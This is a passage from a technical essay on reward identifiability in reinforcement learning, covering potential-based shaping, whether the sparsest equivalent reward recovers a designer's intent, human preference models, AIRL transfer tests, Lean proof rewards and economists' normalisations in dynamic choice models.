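In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), practitioners only chose between finished reward functions. Its follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. Eleven practitioners tuned the weights on the eight parts of the reward to match the preferences of an expert, who cared most about landing on the pad. Six of them saw a score for how well their reward's rankings of paired video clips matched the expert's, and the other five did not.

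Practitioners who saw the score adjusted the weights 44 times on average, and the others 50 times. Agents trained on the first group's final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of trials, compared with 20% for the second group, although these averages are imprecise because there were so few participants. Muslimani and colleagues counted a landing as successful if at least one leg touched the pad. That standard would itself make a sparse, goal-like reward, yet the practitioners made dozens of attempts to balance eight dense terms.

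These studies give some support to the second premise if "designer's reward" means the standard a designer uses to judge success. If it means the reward in the code, the premise is usually false. The two rarely differ by exactly a potential-based shaping term, so the sparsity rule cannot be expected to recover the designer's standard from the coded reward.

### What people signal

An observer may have only a person's reactions to an agent's behavior, without any code. Such reactions often resemble an advantage function more than a goal-like reward. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. Participants rated each step from −50 to 50. In the first two rounds, the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the participant's group.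 In the third round, it behaved passably for every group.

The first step of the third round was the same for everyone, but its average rating was 9.8 after bad behaviour, −18.3 after passable behaviour and −10.8 after good behaviour. No fixed reward function can produce ratings that depend on what the dog did in earlier rounds. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people rate an action by its advantage over the learner's current policy. This explains why a passable step earned praise only when it was an improvement. The proposal fits the ratings after passable behaviour less well, since a dog whose behaviour had not changed should have received ratings near zero.

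The usual model of how people compare clips of behaviour assumes that they prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead prefer the clip with less regret, the total by which its actions fall short of optimal ones. Regret is the sum of −A*(s, a) over the clip. If every step has a reward of −1, two clips of two steps each both sum to −2, even if one heads for the goal and the other heads away from it. Only the regret model predicts that people will prefer the clip that heads for the goal.

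To test the two models, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game in which each move loses 1 or 2 points depending on the road surface, a coin gains 1, a roadblock loses 1, reaching the destination gains 50 and hitting a sheep loses 50. They then collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model predicted these with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the sum of rewards and 0.69 for guessing (lower is better). The regret model fits better but leaves much of the variation unexplained. Because the participants all knew the true reward, the result is about how people express a known reward rather than what they want.

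Knox and colleagues showed in their 2023 paper that when people judge by regret but an algorithm assumes they judge by sums of reward, the algorithm learns an approximation of the optimal advantage and treats it as the reward. This need not undermine the sparsity rule. With deterministic moves, the exact optimal advantage belongs to the designer's shaping class, so a search for the sparsest equivalent could start from it as well as from any other member. The finding is still a reason not to assume that the learned reward is the one the designer intended.

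If all clips have the same length and people judge them by their summed rewards, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change any predicted preference. In mountain car, where the reward is −1 per step, adding 1 makes every reward zero. An observer who looked for the sparsest reward that fits these preferences would therefore conclude that the designer had no goal. Knox and colleagues recommend including clips that continue after the episode has ended, where every further reward is zero by definition. A clip that reaches the flag early then has a higher sum than one that doesn't, which reveals the penalty for each step.

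The preferences people express also depend on how researchers ask. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed some participants each clip's sum of rewards and others its regret, without telling them to use the number. In both groups, preferences moved towards the displayed quantity. Training people to calculate one of the two quantities had the same effect in the same game. When people moved on to a different game, training on sums still shifted their preferences but training on regret did not, perhaps because the regret training had tired them. Changing only the wording of the question had significant effects in some settings.

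Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues kept the true reward fixed and known throughout, so these shifts came from how people were asked. An observer therefore has to know what question people were answering before sparsity can help recover a designer's reward from their preferences. The same uncertainty affects chat models trained on human preferences. Developers usually treat the learned scores for single responses as rewards, but Knox and colleagues point out that they can also be read as optimal advantages.

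### Rewards from a final check

The first two premises look most secure when a program can check the finished work. For example, developers train language models to write formal proofs with a reward of 1 if the proof checker Lean accepts the whole proof and 0 if it doesn't. The aim here is an outcome, and the reward measures it directly.

The designer's version also has the fewest nonzero entries here. A theorem may have many valid proofs, but far more texts fail the check than pass it, so 0 is the most common grade and subtracting any nonzero constant from the grades would make the reward denser. Weighting the endings by how often the model produces them can reverse this result, as it did in the one-state example. If the model proves a theorem in 70% of attempts and there is no discounting, the equivalent penalty of 1 for failing is sparser than the reward for passing.

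A final check gives little guidance about which step went wrong, so researchers add rewards along the way. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) also score each tactic, a single command in a Lean proof. If the whole proof passes, every tactic scores 1. If it fails, the tactics before the first error get one score, and those from the error onward get another.

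Kim and Yun trained two models with both tactic scores and a final check as rewards, and gave them 64 attempts at each problem. On the MiniF2F benchmark, the share of problems solved rose from 56.7% before this training to 59.2% after it for one model, and from 57.2% to 57.8% for the other. On the ProofNet benchmark, the first model stayed at about 19% and the second rose from 17.7% to 18.5%. Kim and Yun also report that adding tactic scores worked better than using the final check alone in most settings. They judged every model by the share of problems for which it found a complete proof, so the tactic scores were only a means to that end.

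Kim and Yun interpret the tactic scores as approximate potential shaping, where the potential is the probability that the proof so far can be completed. Under exact shaping without discounting, a tactic that raised this probability from 40% to 70% would earn 0.3, and a mistake that then made the proof impossible would earn −0.7. If the probability refers to the model's own attempts, the potential is the model's value function and the shaped reward resembles an advantage. A correct but useless tactic would earn nothing, because it leaves the probability unchanged. In Kim and Yun's method, it earns the same as a useful tactic in the same failed proof, so removing a potential-based shaping term would not leave exactly the reward from the final check.

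Even the reward from the final check becomes dense during training. For each theorem, the model writes a group of proofs, and the training algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each proof's score. If two of eight proofs pass, the average is 0.25, so before rescaling the successful proofs get 0.75 and the others get −0.25. None of these values is zero, although the designer's reward was zero for six of the eight proofs.

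Müller and Kudenko's method for simulated robots keeps the shaping exact. The robot earns 1 for completing a task, such as opening a drawer, and nothing otherwise. A vision model ranks pairs of images by how close they are to completion, and a network learns a potential from these rankings. The method sets the potential to zero in terminal states and keeps it below 0.9 elsewhere, so finishing the task always earns at least 0.1 after shaping. Errors in the rankings may slow learning, but they don't change the optimal policies. Once the potential stops changing, the shaped reward is shaping-equivalent to the original, so a search for sparse equivalents has a chance of finding the original.

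## Whether a shaping class contains one intended reward

Choosing the sparsest reward can recover the designer's reward only if the designer intended a single reward in the shaping class. Cart-pole gives a reason to doubt that designers do. They have written its reward both as a bonus for every step the pole stays up and as a penalty for dropping it. Apart from the time limit, the two rewards rank policies identically when γ is below 1, so it is not obvious that those designers wanted different things.

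On what we can call the ranking view, a designer's intention is an ordering of policies from best to worst. Every reward in the shaping class expresses that ordering, so they all match the intention equally well, just as 20 °C and 68 °F describe the same temperature. On the single-reward view, the intention also covers cases that the ordering leaves open, so one reward in the class can be right about those cases and another wrong.

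### The argument for a ranking

The best argument for the ranking view comes from utility theory. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that a person's choices between gambles determine the person's utilities only up to a positive scale factor and an added constant. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate prove a matching result for rewards. Even if a designer compared every pair of gambles whose prizes are whole trajectories from the same starting state, including trajectories that no real environment would produce, the answers would determine the reward only up to potential shaping and positive scaling. A trajectory's return corresponds to a utility, and shaping adds the same constant, −Φ(s0), to every return from s0. Someone who insists that the door reward is right and the progress reward wrong therefore cannot name two such gambles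 that the rewards rank differently.

The ranking must cover gambles, because a ranking of policies can miss some preferences. Skalse and Abate give an example that amounts to a machine with a button that, when pressed, either leaves the machine on or switches it off for good. One reward gives 1 for a press that leaves it on and 0.5 for a press that switches it off. A second reward swaps these values, and both give 0 for everything else. Whatever the probability of each outcome, a policy's value under either reward is a positive constant times its expected discounted number of presses. Both rewards therefore rank all policies the same way in every environment, although no shaping or scaling turns one into the other. Only a choice between the two outcomes distinguishes them.

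A supporter of the single-reward view can reply that these comparisons keep the starting state, the discount factor and the set of possible states fixed. A designer may have intentions about what should happen when any of these changes.

### The argument for one reward

A designer who wants only the treasure can say so before anyone trains an agent. If someone empties the treasure room, this designer no longer wants the agent to fetch the key, but a designer who wants keys still does. The two designers rank policies identically in the original building, so that ranking cannot fully capture what they intend.

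A good reply in defense of the ranking view is that the original model had no state for an empty treasure room. Once we add one, the two designers rank the new trajectories differently, and their rewards no longer belong to the same shaping class. The difference between the designers is therefore still a difference in rankings, but over a larger set of trajectories.

However, this answer does not help an observer who knows only the smaller ranking and must guess how it extends. Equivalent rewards can lead to different guesses. For example, a program assigns zero to a new door, while the key reward produces an endless loop. Only some guesses match what the designer would say about the new case. The designer may also have no view about a case they never considered, and then no reward in the class is the right one.

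Which side is right therefore depends on what someone wants to do with the reward. Skalse and colleagues propose that ambiguity is harmless if all the rewards that fit the data give the same result in the intended application. In that case, the ranking view is right that there is no reason to choose one reward over another. But if the results differ and the designer would prefer one of them, some rewards in the class are better than others.

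### Uses that need no choice

Comparing policies in the same environment passes this test. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that every reward that explains an entropy-regularised expert gives the same difference in value between any two policies, from any state. In the corridor, for instance, starting at the far wall, the value of walking to the door is 0.81 higher than the value of pushing against the wall for ever, under both the door reward and the progress reward.

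An observer who wants to compare policies, or to train an agent to imitate the expert in the same environment, can therefore use the log-policy reward without searching for a better representative. Skalse and Abate point out that an inferred reward must match the demonstrator's true intentions if it is meant to explain their motives, but not if it is used for imitation.

According to the paper on classification and regressions, the exact reward matters for predictions under new dynamics or a new discount factor, and for interpreting the reward itself. It matters under new dynamics only because that paper's rewards depend on the state and action alone. If the reward can also depend on the next state, as in R(s, a, s'), shaping preserves the ranking of policies under any dynamics, as long as the discount factor stays the same and the reward covers every transition that the new dynamics allow.

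### A reward attached to the action

Suppose an agent can go right, to a goal, or left, into a pit, and either step ends the episode. The designer gives 1 for entering the goal. The optimal value at the start is 1, so the advantage is 0 for going right and −1 for going left. If someone then swaps the effects of the two actions, an agent trained on a reward that still gives −1 for the action "left" will go right, into the pit.

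| Reward | Best action before the swap | Best action after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for entering the goal | Right | Left, to the goal |
| −1 for entering the pit | Right | Left, to the goal |
| 1 for choosing "right" | Right | Right, into the pit |
| −1 for choosing "left" | Right | Right, into the pit |

All four rewards have one nonzero entry on the feasible transitions and the same L1 norm, so sparsity cannot distinguish the two that still work after the swap from the two that fail. The relevant difference here is whether the reward depends on the outcome or on the action.

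The choice of representative also matters if the designer rewards being in a state. Suppose the designer instead gives 1 for the only action available at the goal, which ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, the advantage-like reward gives −0.9 for going left at the start. Written as r(s, a), the designer's reward still works after the swap because it is attached to the goal rather than to the choice that leads there, while the advantage-like reward fails. Both rewards have one nonzero entry, but minimising the L1 norm selects the advantage-like reward because 0.9 is less than 1.

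Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out to solve this problem. Their method, known as AIRL, is a form of adversarial imitation. If the classifier that picks out the expert's steps can score each state and action freely, its ideal score is log π(a | s), the log-policy reward. Fu and colleagues call this reward "entangled" with the dynamics, because it judges each action by what was optimal in the training environment. They therefore split the score into two parts:

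f(s, a, s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

The function g is the reward to keep, and h is a potential that can account for the shaping. Fu and colleagues prove that if the true reward depends only on the state and the dynamics are deterministic, g recovers that reward up to a constant and h recovers the value function up to a constant. The proof also requires that a chain of links connect every pair of states, where two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from some common state.

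Fu and colleagues also state a converse, that a reward can keep the right optimal policies under all dynamics only if it depends on the state alone. This is true of rewards on states and actions when the true reward depends only on the state. It is too strong for rewards that also depend on the next state, because Ng and colleagues proved that full-form shaping keeps the optimal policies under all dynamics.

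### How well state-only rewards transfer

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on random environments with 16 states and four actions, where the true reward was 1 for any action in one particular state. AIRL recovered this reward when g depended only on the state, but recovered a shaped advantage function when g could also depend on the action. Under new random dynamics, optimising the state-only reward led to optimal behaviour, while optimising the shaped advantage function led to behaviour only slightly better than acting at random.

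If the learned advantage function had been exact, choosing its sparsest equivalent would also have recovered the true reward here. The true reward is nonzero on four of 64 state-action pairs. If the transition probabilities come from a continuous distribution, a nonzero shaping term is almost certainly zero on at most 15 pairs, and so nonzero on at least 49. The uniqueness condition then covers any reward with up to 24 nonzero entries.

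Harder tests used simulated bodies. In one, a point had to reach a goal in a maze whose wall had a gap on the left during training and on the right during testing. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. Rewards that depended on actions favored the old path, which was now blocked. In another test, a four-legged robot learned to run, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. An agent trained on AIRL's state-only reward learned to turn and crawl with its back legs. It scored 130 on average over five runs, compared with 316 for an agent trained on the true reward and −59 for a policy copied from the intact robot.

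Restricting the reward to states can make imitation worse when the environment stays the same. On Half-Cheetah, a standard running task, imitation scored 892 with a state-only reward and 1,840 with an unrestricted one. A state-only reward also can't penalize effort, which depends on actions, unless the state records it.

Kang argues that AIRL's classifier shows only how often the expert takes each action. Turning this into a reward requires four conditions: a state-only reward, deterministic dynamics, linked states that cover the environment, and training that reaches its exact optimum. If any condition fails, the ambiguity can return. With random dynamics, for instance, a potential can go undetected if its expected value at the next state is the same for every action. The random environments probably did not have this problem because four actions in each of 16 states impose 48 conditions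 on the potential, which rule out all but a constant.

The states of a chessboard are not linked if every action moves the agent to a neighbouring square, because the agent then alternates between white and black. With γ = 0.9, a potential of 1 on white squares and 0 on black ones turns a reward of zero everywhere into a reward of −1 for each step from a white square and 0.9 for each step from a black one. Both rewards depend only on the state, and every policy is optimal under both. If someone then adds an action for staying put, an agent with the shaped state-only reward can stay on a black square for ever and get a discounted return of 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9. The sparsest reward in the class is zero everywhere, so choosing it avoids this mistake if the designer had no preference.

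*Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) repeated this kind of transfer test on five simulated robot tasks, with AIRL among the baselines. It added a penalty meant to stop the reward from relying on features peculiar to some of the demonstrations. Under changed dynamics, agents trained on rewards learned with the penalty did better than those trained on rewards learned without it. The form of the reward therefore does not guarantee the best transfer when a neural network learns the reward from finite data.

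### A different discount factor

A shaped reward may stop being equivalent to the original when the discount factor changes, even if it keeps the full form R(s, a, s'). Suppose a driver chooses between a road that gives a reward of 1 at each of ten steps and a road that gives a reward of 5 at once and ends the trip. With γ = 0.9, the long road is better because it is worth 6.513. Shaping can move the long road's ten rewards back to the junction and then subtract 5 from both options, which leaves a single reward of 1.513 for choosing the long road.

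| Discount factor | Long road, designer's reward | Short road, designer's reward | Long road, sparse reward | Short road, sparse reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.513 | 5 | 1.513 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 3.239 | 5 | 1.513 | 0 |

The short road becomes better under the designer's reward when γ falls below about 0.83, but the long road is still better under the sparse reward at γ = 0.7. No sparsest equivalent can reverse the ranking of the two roads as γ changes, wherever its single nonzero entry is. For example, putting the reward on the last step of the long road requires a reward of 1.513/0.9⁹ = 3.91 there. At γ = 0.7, this is worth only 0.16 at the junction, but the short road is worth zero. The discount factor changes the size of a single reward's value but never its sign, so a single reward cannot represent a trade-off between a smaller reward now and a larger one later.

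Skalse and Abate prove that if data cannot distinguish rewards that differ by shaping at one discount factor, then at any other discount factor, however close, some rewards that fit the data have different optimal policies. This holds unless the agent's actions never affect where it goes. The rewards that fit the data always include pairs that are as far apart as possible, at distance 1 on a scale where 0 means that two rewards rank policies identically.

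Their example has three states. The agent can go from the first to the last directly or take a detour through the middle one. A potential of X in the middle state leaves the detour's value unchanged at the original discount factor γ, but adds (γ − γ')X at a new discount factor γ'. Suppose the designer gives 1 for going directly and nothing for the detour, with γ = 0.9 and X = 200. The shaped rewards for the detour's two steps are 180 and −200. At γ' = 0.89, the detour is worth 180 − 178 = 2, more than the direct route's 1.

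A preference for sparse rewards would rule out this potential, and Skalse and Abate discuss restrictions of this kind. They note that no two rewards that are each nonzero on a single transition differ by shaping, so the theorem does not apply if the true and learned rewards both have this form. This is correct when the rewards are compared on every conceivable transition, but the key and treasure rewards are a counterexample when only feasible transitions are considered. Skalse and Abate also note that if the true reward is probably sparse and the learning method looks for a sparse reward, guarantees that hold for sparse rewards will probably apply. This argument does not apply to the driver, because the designer's reward is nonzero on all 11 steps and its sparsest equivalents are nonzero on only one.

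### Starting points, readers and learners

Equivalent rewards can also rank starting states differently. Shaping changes every return from a state by the same amount, but the amount differs between states. Under the door reward, starting one step from the door is worth 1 and starting three steps away is worth 0.81. Under the progress reward, the values are 2 and 3.81, so the farther start is worth more. Under the advantage-like reward, every start is worth 0. Someone using a learned reward to decide where to put a robot therefore needs more than the ranking of policies from each state. Skalse and colleagues show that comparing trajectories that start in different states rules out any potential that differs between those states.

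The best representative to show someone who is checking a reward also depends on what they are checking. Suppose the designer of the two roads meant to give a reward of 50 for the short road but typed 5. A reader of the original reward can see the 5 and question it. In the sparse version, the mistake replaces a reward of 43.487 for taking the short road with a reward of 1.513 for taking the long one, and neither number appears in the designer's plan. The sparse version is easier to use for a reader who only wants to predict the driver's choice.

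Equivalent rewards also differ in how quickly an agent learns from them. If only the door is rewarded, an agent that starts at the far end of a ten-step corridor and moves at random takes 110 steps on average to receive its first nonzero reward. With the advantage-like reward, it receives a penalty the first time it steps back, which happens after about two steps on average. A designer who wants fast training has good reason to use the advantage-like reward if it is available, whether or not it expresses the intention naturally.

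### What economists set to zero

Economists who use dynamic discrete choice models, which describe choices over time, usually pick one reward from a shaping class by giving one action a known payoff, often zero. In Kang's example, Rust's 1987 model of when a bus company replaces an engine, that action is replacing the engine, and its payoff comes from the model's specification rather than from data on the company's choices. Kang calls the assumption a normalisation and not a restriction because it fixes the reward without limiting which behaviour the model can explain.

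The choice of potential can change the model's predictions. Suppose a firm outside a market can stay out and earn nothing, or enter at a cost of 10. A firm in the market can stay and earn 2 a year, or leave and sell its equipment for 5. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, giving the state "in the market" a potential of 5 makes the payoff for leaving zero, while a potential of 11.11 makes the payoff for entering zero.

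| Action | Actual payoff | Leaving set to zero | Entering set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Enter | −10 | −5.5 | 0 |
| Stay in | 2 | 1.5 | 0.89 |
| Leave | 5 | 0 | −6.11 |

All three columns explain the same behaviour. They also give the same prediction for a subsidy of 2 for entering, because adding 2 to the same row of each column leaves the differences between the columns unchanged. They give different predictions for a policy that raises resale prices by a fifth. The actual payoff for leaving rises from 5 to 6, so more firms leave. An economist who has set that payoff to zero predicts no change, because zero raised by a fifth is still zero. One who has set the payoff for entering to zero lowers the payoff for leaving from −6.11 to −7.33 and predicts that fewer firms will leave.

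Choosing the sparsest reward does not solve this problem, because six different equivalents, including both of the economists' versions, tie with two nonzero entries each, while the actual payoffs have three.

The economics literature documents both effects. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) warns that setting one action's payoff to zero is "not innocuous", because it can affect predictions about new policies and estimates of other quantities. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey, reports that the resulting bias can reverse the sign of an estimated effect.

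Economists have therefore studied which predictions survive the choice of normalisation. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, show that choice data can determine some predictions without determining the payoffs. Their framework covers many kinds of policy, including changes to the available actions. *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (2026) states that the data can determine a prediction only if every member of the equivalence class implies the same one. It also warns against trusting predictions that vary within the class but look certain once the researcher imposes a normalisation. An observer who picks the sparsest reward and reports what it implies for a new discount factor makes this mistake.

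Fewer predictions are reliable when firms compete. According to the survey of dynamic games, a subsidy to one firm changes that firm's behaviour, which affects its rival much as a change in transition probabilities would. The rival's response depends on payoffs that the data do not determine, so even the effect of a fixed subsidy may be uncertain. The survey suggests reporting a range of possible effects or collecting other data.

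Other data can replace an assumed value with a measured one. If the economist learns that used equipment sells for 5, this fixes the potential, and the actual payoffs follow. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes a general normalisation that fixes the average reward in each state under some reference policy. Setting one action's reward to zero is a special case, as is making the rewards in each state add up to zero. If a separate data set records actual rewards under the reference policy, the researcher can use their average in each state instead of assuming a value. In medicine, for example, records of how patients fared under standard care could supply these averages. Once one equivalent reward is known, switching to another normalisation requires solving only a linear equation, so a researcher can compute several and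 see whether the prediction changes.

### Choosing a reward for its use

When a prediction does change, Lazzati and Metelli propose choosing the decision whose largest loss, across all the rewards that fit the data, is smallest. The loss might be the value lost by following a policy in a new environment, or the error in an estimate of how much better one policy is than another. Their paper, *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, criticises the usual practice of picking an arbitrary reward that fits the data and acting as if it were true.

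For example, suppose the driver's discount factor falls to 0.7, and only two rewards are possible: the designer's payments along the roads and the single reward of 1.513. Taking the long road loses 5 − 3.239 = 1.761 if the first is true and nothing if the second is. Taking the short road loses nothing if the first is true and 1.513 if the second is. Under the safest policy, the driver takes the long road 46% of the time, which limits the expected loss from not knowing which reward is true to 0.81 in either case. If that loss is too large, the remedy is to collect more data.

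The method needs its own assumption about which rewards are possible. If the driver allows every reward in the shaping class, the potentials have no upper limit, and neither does the worst-case loss. Lazzati and Metelli avoid this by requiring every reward to lie between 0 and 1. Comparing two policies at the original discount factor doesn't require such a limit to handle shaping, because all the equivalent rewards give the same difference in expected return.

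Lazzati and Metelli show that when the decision is which reward to report, and the loss is its distance from the true one, the safest report may not fit the evidence. Suppose an observer of the one-room treasure task knows that the designer gave either 0.729 for taking the key or 1 for entering the treasure room. The reward closest to both in squared distance is halfway between them, with 0.3645 for taking the key and 0.5 for entering the treasure room. It ranks policies correctly in the original building, but the observer knows that the designer did not write it.
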